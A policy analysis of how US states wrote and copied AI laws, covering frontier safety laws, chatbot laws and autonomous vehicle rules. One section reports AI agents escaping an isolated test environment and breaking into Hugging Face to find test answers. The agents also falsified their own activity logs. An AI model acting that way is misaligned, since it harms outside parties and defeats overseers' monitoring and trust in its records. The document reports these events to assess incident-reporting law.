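State guidance on AI in schools gives more direct evidence of where officials get their ideas, because many of the documents cite their sources. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines guidance from education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico. The guidance is not binding and was written by agencies rather than legislatures.

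Twenty-one of the 36 departments cited another state, for a total of 61 citations. In only eight of these did the department acknowledge taking something specific, as Wisconsin did when it described material as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 were footnotes, reading lists and links. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington, which all published early, were among the most cited. But only four other states cited California, which published second.

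Outside organizations were a more common source. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cited TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes a guidance template. Wyoming used its text word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Departments in the same region were no more likely than others to cite the same sources. Someone looking only at dates could easily conclude that the states had copied each other.

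Citations are an imperfect record of influence, since officials can copy a document without citing it or cite one they barely used. So Memon and colleagues also compared the texts with TeachAI's and found 88 nearly identical sentences.

An outside group could keep improving its template bill during a federal moratorium on state AI laws, so states that rely on the template could start passing laws again soon after the moratorium ended.

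## The record of AI safety laws: what spread, what changed and what stalled

Three frontier safety laws are too few for a statistical model, but their clauses can be traced individually. The earliest bill to trace is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Several of its features reappeared in New York the next year, so a study of enacted laws alone would miss where those features came from.

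### The vetoed bill and its replacement

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state frontier bills, the bill would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and keep a "kill switch" that could shut a model down completely. It would also have required yearly outside audits and made companies that rent out computing power check who their customers were.

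Many opponents called the dangers hypothetical. Eight of California's members of Congress made that objection in a letter to Newsom, and OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

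The same objection applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, because it also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The two bills differed much more in what they required of developers than in which models they covered, so the burden on the industry probably mattered more to the veto than the message suggests.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. His office announced on July 9, 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was adding disclosure rules based on the report.

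Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test their models and write safety protocols. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning those promises into law to create "a level playing field". The bill set no safety standard of its own. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

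Even this version lost provisions before it passed. CSIS found that legislators added outside audits in July but removed them from the final text. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, as Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). Late amendments also narrowed which employees the whistleblower rules protect, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

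SB 53 did not gain its disclosure rules until July, after New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, so New York could not have based its original bill on them. California might have been responding to New York, but a simpler explanation is that both states were working from SB 1047 and the long argument over it.

### New York replaces its own text

New York's original bill used SB 1047's 72-hour deadline and its main test, which was more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered some much cheaper models made by distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one. CSIS suggests that legislators added this provision after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable distilled model in January 2025.

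The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself had found to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, MultiState reported while the governor was deciding whether to sign. This prohibition went further than California's bill. Early versions also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

The amended law contains none of this. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment repeals the whole article that the legislature passed in 2025 and replaces it. The new article keeps the 72-hour deadline, adopts California's $500 million revenue test, lowers the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophe from 100 to 50, and adds the risk that a model escapes human control.

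With the release ban removed, none of the three enacted laws directly stops a developer from releasing a model it considers dangerous. The developer breaks the law only if doing so violates its own published framework, or if it hides or misstates the risk.

### What Illinois copied and what it added

Illinois legislators drew on both laws. A Senate floor amendment replaced all of SB 315's original text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The Senate passed the new version on May 21, 2026, and the legislature completed work on it eight days later.

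The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models "every 3 months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". California's law has the same phrase apart from the numeral, as quoted in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* from Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives the summaries. Illinois also took New York's requirement, absent from California's law, that large developers file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The wording is nearly identical to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, but New York requires a new filing every two years and Illinois every year.

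| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
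| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who manage incident risks | None | For employees who manage incident risks |
| Filing on ownership | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
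| City and county rules | Barred if adopted since the start of 2025 and about catastrophic risk | Not mentioned | Barred for frontier models |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except for frameworks and audits |

The largest addition in Illinois is a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls a first for a state AI law. California and New York both considered audits but dropped them. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version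 of the report.

The audit covers compliance with only the section of the law on safety frameworks, which developers write themselves. A company could therefore get a good report by carefully following a weak framework. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the law does not require auditors to check whether a developer reported every incident it should have. However, auditors must assess the company's internal controls in detail, which may reveal other problems.

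Illinois also protected its audit requirement against weaker federal rules. Like California, it lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. If Congress passed a law with no audit requirement and no preemption clause, developers would still need audits in Illinois.

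Illinois's clause on local government is narrower than the same law firm's description of it as a ban on any local regulation of AI. It reserves to the state only "the regulation of artificial intelligence frontier models", so Chicago could probably still regulate how landlords use AI to screen tenants. Even so, two of the three states that have resisted federal preemption of their frontier laws have preempted their own cities on the same subject.

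Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 makes similar documents mandatory but leaves people's existing rights to sue unchanged, so the two bills would have different legal effects despite sharing much of their content.

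### Frontier bills that have not passed

At least five other states had considered similar bills by December 2026, but none had become the fourth frontier law. The bills in Michigan and Massachusetts show that not every bill stayed close to California's text, and that staying close was not enough to get a bill passed.

Massachusetts S 2630 closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds, definition of catastrophe and 15-day deadline, and it leaves audits optional. Michigan HB 4668 uses an older test based on cost. It covers developers that have spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million on all their models in the past year. It requires audits but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS, whose comparison runs through June 2026, placed both bills at an early stage and thought legislators might weaken Michigan's audit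 rule.

The other three bills were in states where Republicans dominate the legislature. Utah's HB 286 had a Republican sponsor, but the White House pressed legislators to drop it, and it did not become law. Nebraska's LB 1083 and Tennessee's HB 1898 did not lead to frontier laws either.

Utah's bill would have been the best test so far of whether Republicans would follow other Republicans on AI safety laws, as municipal officials did in experiments by Butler and colleagues. The White House's intervention also fits the coercion theory, and it came in a state where the president's party had influence over legislators. Presidential opposition did not stop New York or Illinois, which have Democratic governors and legislatures.

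But these failures are weak evidence of coercion, because most AI bills fail anyway. If each of the five bills had the same 12 percent chance of passing as the average state AI bill in 2025, all five would fail about 53 percent of the time without any pressure from Washington. Utah's bill is the only one for which there is a specific reason to think federal pressure mattered, and even it might have failed for other reasons.

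### Chatbot laws spread much further

States enacted 14 companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. Most built on California's and New York's laws, which require companies to make clear that the user is talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In the same period, Illinois was the only additional state whose legislature passed a frontier AI law.

The difference fits the theory of free-riding. Ohio gets some of the benefit of California's frontier law without passing its own, but parents in Ohio who want chatbot warnings may need Ohio to require them.

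Two other explanations fit the record equally well. The exemption for child safety in the president's executive order made chatbots a safer subject for states to regulate. Families who say a chatbot harmed their child can also testify about it, while the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent have not happened. The record doesn't show how much each cause mattered, because chatbot laws have all three advantages.

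Some of the chatbot laws have the same title, which suggests that legislators used a shared template. That template could as easily have come from an advocacy group or a company as from another state. For example, TeachAI, rather than a state, supplied a template for school guidance.

### Why few states wanted Colorado's law

Colorado enacted the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It required developers, and the businesses that use their systems, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI plays a large part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Legislators in four other states introduced close copies, but none had passed by June 2025. Virginia's legislature passed a related bill in 2025, but the state's Republican governor vetoed it.

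The content of Colorado's law discouraged other states from copying it, even though Colorado was an early adopter whose Democratic governor and legislature should have made it an attractive model for other Democratic states. The law applied to employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals, which exist in every legislator's district, whereas frontier laws apply to a few developers, most of which already publish safety frameworks. It also dealt with discrimination and put new burdens on businesses, two features that divided the parties over the earlier AI bills that Jacobson and colleagues examined.

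In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Because the law had not taken effect, legislators elsewhere who were then deciding whether to copy it could not have known whether it reduced discrimination. They could see that businesses were fighting it and that Colorado's own legislature was hesitating, so anything they learned from Colorado was about the politics and the likely cost of compliance.

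### Which mechanism explains the frontier laws?

State legislators coordinated their frontier bills, CSIS reports, and many of the same advocacy groups, experts and companies took part in each debate. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. Wiener, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores and Illinois Representative Daniel Didech wrote the three frontier laws. In September 2026 they jointly called on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

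A network like this can spread a law without any state studying another's results. It is also too simple to say that California influenced Illinois, because the same people may have influenced both. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as having inspired the New York and Illinois laws, which is fair for the final texts but not for New York's original bill.

One of the most widely copied provisions, the threshold of 10^26 operations, came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Most state frontier bills then adopted it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is now law in three states.

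Illinois probably would have considered a frontier law without California's example. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would also have regulated large developers, with a test of $100 million in yearly computing costs like Michigan's. The text of Illinois's legislation changed after California and New York acted, so their influence is easier to see in its wording than in the state's decision to regulate.

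Emulation explains part of the Illinois law's text. Illinois passed the law quickly and repeated long passages from California and New York, both large states with Democratic governments. But its drafters also chose between the two laws, taking California's whistleblower rules, which New York lacks, and New York's shorter deadline and higher penalties. They then added the audits that both states had rejected. Legislators who only wanted to resemble California would have had no reason to make these choices.

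There is some evidence, mainly from New York, that states competed for AI companies. New York weakened its law until it was close to California's, as a state would if it feared that stricter rules would drive those companies away. Newsom also praised SB 53 for keeping California ahead in innovation. But developers could not escape New York's law by moving away, and lobbying against the original bill explains the change at least as well.

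Illinois acted partly out of frustration with Congress. Before signing SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as part of a national standard driven by the states. States can therefore adopt the same rule in response to federal inaction, or be stopped by federal pressure, without learning from one another.

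Party cannot be the whole explanation either. All three states have Democratic governments, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classifies the bill's sponsorship as "broadly bipartisan". The Illinois Republicans who sponsored it had no Republican-led state's example to follow.

### What the companies wanted

OpenAI's position changed more than any legislature's. It opposed SB 1047 and, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), also opposed SB 53. It then endorsed Illinois SB 315, calling the approach "reverse federalism", in which states would pass matching laws that together served as the national standard Congress had not written. In August 2026, it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", as Chen reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

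OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law is roughly what the California effect predicts. Once OpenAI had to publish a framework for California, a matching rule in Illinois required little extra work and also bound its competitors. Illinois's law is stricter than California's, so the endorsement is harder to explain as a search for the weakest possible rule. OpenAI may have judged that a yearly audit was worth accepting to avoid many different state laws.

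The companies also shaped the laws before they endorsed any. While states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law. Some of the influence therefore ran from company practice to California's rule, the reverse of the California effect, and from there to New York and Illinois.

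A law that requires little of developers spreads easily, but it is also limited in what it can achieve. If a developer would have published a safety framework anyway, a law requiring one may change little at first, beyond penalizing the developer for ignoring the framework and making it harder to withdraw. The count of three states with frontier laws therefore overstates how much state legislators have changed the largest developers' behavior.

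### Could anyone have learned from results?

Illinois legislators could not have based their votes on evidence that frontier AI laws prevent harm. They voted less than five months after California's SB 53 took effect, and Illinois's first incident report is not due until January 2029.

Ziosi argues that SB 53 is partly meant to produce such evidence. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait, so the law makes companies disclose what they know about the risks. By that argument, Illinois's decision to delay its framework and audit requirements until 2028 is useful because legislators will have time to change them after seeing two years of results from California.

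The first real test came sooner, in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the connection between that environment and the internet and used it to get out. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them, according to a paper for the California State Assembly. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted two and a half days.

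California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, an official in the state emergency office, told legislators at an August 10 hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made the same point about the law soon after the attack.

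LawAI, a legal research institute, explains why by going through the four kinds of incident that SB 53 covers:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

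Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three do not apply. The fourth might, because the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception. But it is unclear whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe as the law defines it, and LawAI doubted that the attack met every part of the test.

Illinois had copied all four of California's categories two months before the attack. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but the deadline doesn't apply to an incident that no developer has to report. States that copy a law before anyone has tried it risk copying its gaps, as Illinois did with California's.

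New York and Illinois have not yet started enforcing their laws, so they can still respond to what happened in California. If either state broadened its list of incidents for that reason, it would be good evidence of learning, because the change would correct a fault that appeared in practice. Copying California's text in May was not good evidence of learning.

Some people think California should have enacted SB 1047. Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack, but he was judging his own bill, and nobody can check how it would have worked because it never became law. Two of the members of Congress who had opposed it, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

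The argument for mandatory audits is stronger. Outside researchers investigated the attack, but only because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected unusual activity weeks earlier, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. In Illinois, a developer could not refuse an audit, and the auditor would have a legal right to the material needed for it. But the first audits are more than a year away, and they will check compliance with safety frameworks, which may not cover everything that went wrong in July.

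### Enforcement so far

California's SB 53 is the only state frontier law in force, and no penalty under it appears to have become public. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was complying and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Six months later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

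On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit appears to rest on older laws. On its first page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

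The state could still use SB 53 in the case by arguing that OpenAI violated it, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". Some of the accusations are close to what SB 53 forbids. For example, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies, and SB 53 penalizes large developers that fail to follow their published frameworks.

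The choice of laws affects what the state can win. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so one company would have to commit 400 violations to face the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order about how it tests models could matter much more than a $1 million fine.

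OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled.

States without frontier laws have used the same kind of general law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over ChatGPT's risks to the public. PPC Land (2026) lists the grounds as deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. After the Hugging Face attack, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

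These cases depend on what a company has already done or said, so they are a poor substitute for rules that make developers plan ahead. They are also slow, and a judge with no special knowledge of AI may have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard. But a state attorney general can sue a developer even if the legislature hasn't passed an AI safety law, and a federal law that displaced only rules written for AI could leave that power in place.

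## The autonomous vehicle record

States have been passing laws on self-driving cars, one kind of AI, since 2011, more than a decade before their first frontier safety law. Since 2017, Congress has tried and failed to pass a national law that would override some of those state laws.

### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driver

Federal regulators set standards for vehicle construction and performance. States license drivers, register cars, write traffic laws and require insurance. Self-driving cars blur this division, according to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the District of Columbia's transportation department. The software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. A rule about stopping for school buses is a traffic law when a person is driving, but it starts to look like a vehicle standard when software is.

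The preemption clause in the 1966 federal car safety law applies only where a federal safety standard is in effect. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, a state may then set its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if it is identical to the federal one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has long had standards for brakes and seatbelts but not for how well software must drive. In July 2026, it was still developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If those requirements become a safety standard, they could displace some state rules without a new act of Congress.

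The same law has a savings clause that preserves common-law liability, so an injured person can sue a company that met the federal standard unless the claim conflicts with a federal rule. The Supreme Court held this in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc.* (2000), a case about airbags.

Whether the airbag claim conflicted with federal law depended on why regulators had let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints. In the 1970s, Congress stopped regulators from relying on a device that locked the ignition until people buckled up, because the public disliked it so much. By 1984, regulators feared a similar backlash against airbags, which were expensive and could injure children. They required automatic restraints in only 10 percent of new cars at first, and hoped that a mix of devices would show which worked best. By five votes to four, the Court held that federal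 law preempted the lawsuit because a state-law duty to install airbags would obstruct that plan.

In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), the Court reached the opposite result under the same statute. Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a minivan. Two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. Federal rules allowed either belt in that seat, but only because regulators thought the lap-and-shoulder belt, though better, wasn't worth its cost there. The Court reasoned that many safety rules involve a judgment about cost, and that regulators who make such a judgment may intend only to set a minimum.

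In both cases the justices gave weight to the position of the federal government, which supported preemption in *Geier* and opposed it in *Williamson*. An administration can therefore affect whether a state claim survives by telling the Court what a federal rule was meant to achieve.

If a future federal standard let companies build self-driving cars with either cameras alone or cameras and laser sensors, it would preempt a state law requiring laser sensors. A family's lawsuit claiming that laser sensors would have prevented a crash could probably still proceed, unless regulators had wanted both designs on the road. Without a federal standard on sensors, the preemption clause would not block the state law.

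### How state laws spread

Nevada authorized autonomous vehicles in 2011. Coverager's *Driverless Vehicles Enacted Legislation* gives the number of states where legislators introduced bills in each of the next few years, and other surveys counted the states that had acted.

| Year | States with new bills | States that had acted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | | 1 |
| 2012 | 6 | |
| 2013 | 9 | |
| 2014 | 12 | |
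| 2015 | 16 | |
| 2016 | 20 | |
| 2017 | 33 | 15 |
| 2018 | | 22 |
| 2021 | | 29 |
| 2025 | 25 | |

The 2018 figure comes from Low (2018), and the 2021 figure comes from Nowakowski and Henneman's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a paper by legislative staff in Montana. The 2021 count may include governors' orders, so the last column may not be fully consistent. Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025) counted 67 bills in 2025, but only four states and the District of Columbia had enacted laws that year.

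These laws crossed party lines in a way that frontier safety laws have not. The first 15 states to pass them included Alabama, Tennessee and Utah as well as California, New York and Vermont. One likely reason is that many of these laws gave companies new permissions, so the industry had a reason to help them spread, while frontier laws give companies new duties.

The laws vary widely in what they permit. Georgia doesn't require a person to have a driver's license while the automated system is driving. Arizona began with a 2015 executive order that directed state agencies to "undertake any necessary steps" to support testing, according to NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*. California requires separate permits for testing and deployment, along with insurance and regular reports. New York's restrictions make testing impractical, and Alabama and Louisiana allow only commercial vehicles, according to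 MultiState's *Autonomous Vehicles*. A table in the survey by Buckley and colleagues shows 23 states allowing some kind of deployment in June 2023. By April 2026, a MultiState map showed 26 states allowing full deployment.

Some details suggest copying or a common source. Eight states and the District of Columbia, for example, require the same $5 million in insurance. Many states also took definitions from a scale of automation levels written by SAE, an engineering society, much as the computing threshold in the frontier laws came from a federal order.

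States even had a model statute, proposed in 2019 by a national commission that drafts uniform state laws. It would require every self-driving car to have a registered company legally responsible for its driving. That company would count as the driver and get the ticket if the car ran a red light. A state could refuse to register a car without such a company. Buckley and colleagues found that states had adopted the model's provisions unevenly, partly because many had already passed their own laws. A model statute may do more to make laws uniform if it is available before states start legislating.

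### What drove adoption

*The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) uses the NCSL database to describe autonomous vehicle laws from 2010 to 2023. It compares states on commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operators, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data. Eighteen states had authorized testing on public roads, but only five had addressed privacy. Northeastern states tended to be cautious, while southern states such as Texas and Florida were more permissive. The study does not test why states adopted these laws.

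Which states have privacy rules depends on what researchers count. The five states with privacy rules were California, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania. The survey by Buckley and colleagues lists nine states for privacy at about the same date, and only California is on both lists. The longer list appears to include general consumer privacy laws, which apply to a car company's data whether or not they mention cars.

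That overlap is part of Mallinson and colleagues' argument about AI. New AI rules come on top of older laws written without AI in mind. Most states, for instance, require a license to measure precise locations with laser sensors. Those rules are meant for surveyors, but a state that distrusted self-driving cars could try to apply them to the cars' sensors.

Mallinson and colleagues also expected gridlock in Congress to leave AI policy largely to the states, as it had with vehicles. So far they have been right. They were less sure that differences between state rules would be useful. States might learn from each other's rules, but companies would pay to follow all of them and could also play states off against each other. They thought autonomous vehicles might need unified federal standards, so their study is more a prediction that states will lead than an argument that they should.

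Open questions included whether states learned from each other and whether they competed. In *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, Robles and Mallinson (2024) compared pairs of states to see which followed which, and interviewed officials. They concluded that learning drove early adoption, with help from intergovernmental organizations and private companies. "States don't compete," Robles told Penn State. The university's article *Lehigh Valley, Harrisburg professors win best research article award* reports that the study included 13 interviews in 12 states, and that income, ideology and economic uncertainty also influenced adoption.

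This evidence is better than adoption dates alone because officials could explain where they had looked for advice. But officials may prefer to say they were learning rather than competing for business, and Arizona's order seems clearly to have been an invitation to companies. The early adopters also had few results to learn from, since hardly any driverless cars were on the road. They were probably learning what the technology was and how to write a law about it, often from the companies that wanted one. Illinois's frontier AI law came about similarly.

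### The federal bills

In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act. Both dealt with preemption, safety standards, exemptions, cybersecurity and privacy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*. The full Senate never voted on its bill.

The 2017 House bill would have made preemption begin earlier. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless their rules were identical to a federal standard. Current law applies the same test, but only after regulators have issued a standard. The House bill would have preempted state performance rules immediately, even though NHTSA had no standards to replace them, so it would have worked like a moratorium on those rules until the agency acted. States would have kept their usual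 authority over licensing, insurance and traffic.

| Bill | How far it got | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | Passed the House | Would have displaced state rules on design, construction and performance |
| AV START Act, 2017 | Approved by a Senate committee | Also addressed state preemption |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | House subcommittee, 12–11, in February | Would preempt state autonomous vehicle laws |
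| Trucking framework in the BUILD America 250 Act, 2026 | House committee, 62–2, in May | Would move driverless trucks from state-by-state rules to a federal framework |

The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act would require a new federal safety standard for autonomous vehicles, unlike any NHTSA has written, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The bill would also let companies build cars without steering wheels. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo and others supported the bill and that unions resisted it.

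The bill began with sponsors from both parties. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, then withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the draft, though she still expected an agreement. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the disputed points included preemption and how much data companies would have to provide. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told the subcommittee that the group had "grave concerns" about such a "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority" (Brooks (2026)).

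The trucking framework did much better. Trucks routinely cross state lines, which makes the case for a single national rule easier to accept. But the 62–2 vote was on a large transportation bill, so it is weak evidence of how many members supported this part of it. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026) called the framework the first national one for autonomous vehicles, though it still needed a vote of the full House. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that states were still writing their own rules for driverless trucks, amid public wariness and some litigation.

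Neither 2026 bill appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take office in January has to be reintroduced.

### What happened without a federal statute

Companies expanded anyway. Buckley and colleagues list driverless services in Phoenix, San Francisco, Austin, Las Vegas, Atlanta and Los Angeles, and automated freight in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. Companies had announced plans for at least eight more cities in 2026. Waymo alone now gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

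Two of those first six cities are in California, which has some of the strictest rules. Its permit requirements evidently did not keep companies out, though they may have come despite the rules because California has the engineers, investors and customers they need. The clearest delays are in places that don't allow deployment at all. In the District of Columbia, for example, several companies were testing while they waited for the law to let them carry passengers.

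Mallinson and colleagues give good reasons to think that differing rules raise costs, since a company has to learn and meet each state's requirements. The pattern of deployment doesn't show how large those costs were, or how much sooner companies would have expanded under one national law.

Uniform federal rules have also delayed autonomous vehicles, because regulators wrote them for cars with human drivers. Under NHTSA's standards, a car without a brake pedal needs an exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, got one only in the summer of 2026, and in September Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process. The Transportation Department has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

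Safety data took a long time to become useful. The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2021) judged that the information Pennsylvania collected was probably too limited for a safety analysis, and that California's was only slightly more detailed. It cited an estimate by RAND, a research organization, that at the pace of testing then, companies would need more than 500 years on the road to show that their cars were as safe as human drivers.

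In 2021, NHTSA used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes, which created a national reporting system without a new statute. Companies also began driving far more miles. Waymo's own analyses have found that its vehicles had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are much rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (2021) reports an estimated 36,096 US road deaths in 2019, or about 1.1 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 200 million miles of human driving would result in only about two deaths, so a difference of one or two deaths between human drivers and a robotaxi company could easily be chance.

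A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The state acted on something its own officers saw, and it restricted the cars only on freeways, where the problem occurred, so they kept running on city streets.

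California's order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Other states benefited without acting themselves, a version of the California effect. The order also shows why the division between regulating vehicles and regulating driving is hard to maintain. Closing a road to some vehicles is traffic regulation, which states have always done, but California did it because of how the software performed. If Congress displaced state rules on performance, Waymo could argue that it had also displaced orders like this one.

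### How far the comparison with AI models goes

With both autonomous vehicles and frontier models, states acted first, companies asked for one national rule, and Congress could not agree on how much state law to displace. Some AI bills also try to separate developing a model from using it, a distinction that may prove as hard to maintain as the one between a car and its driver.

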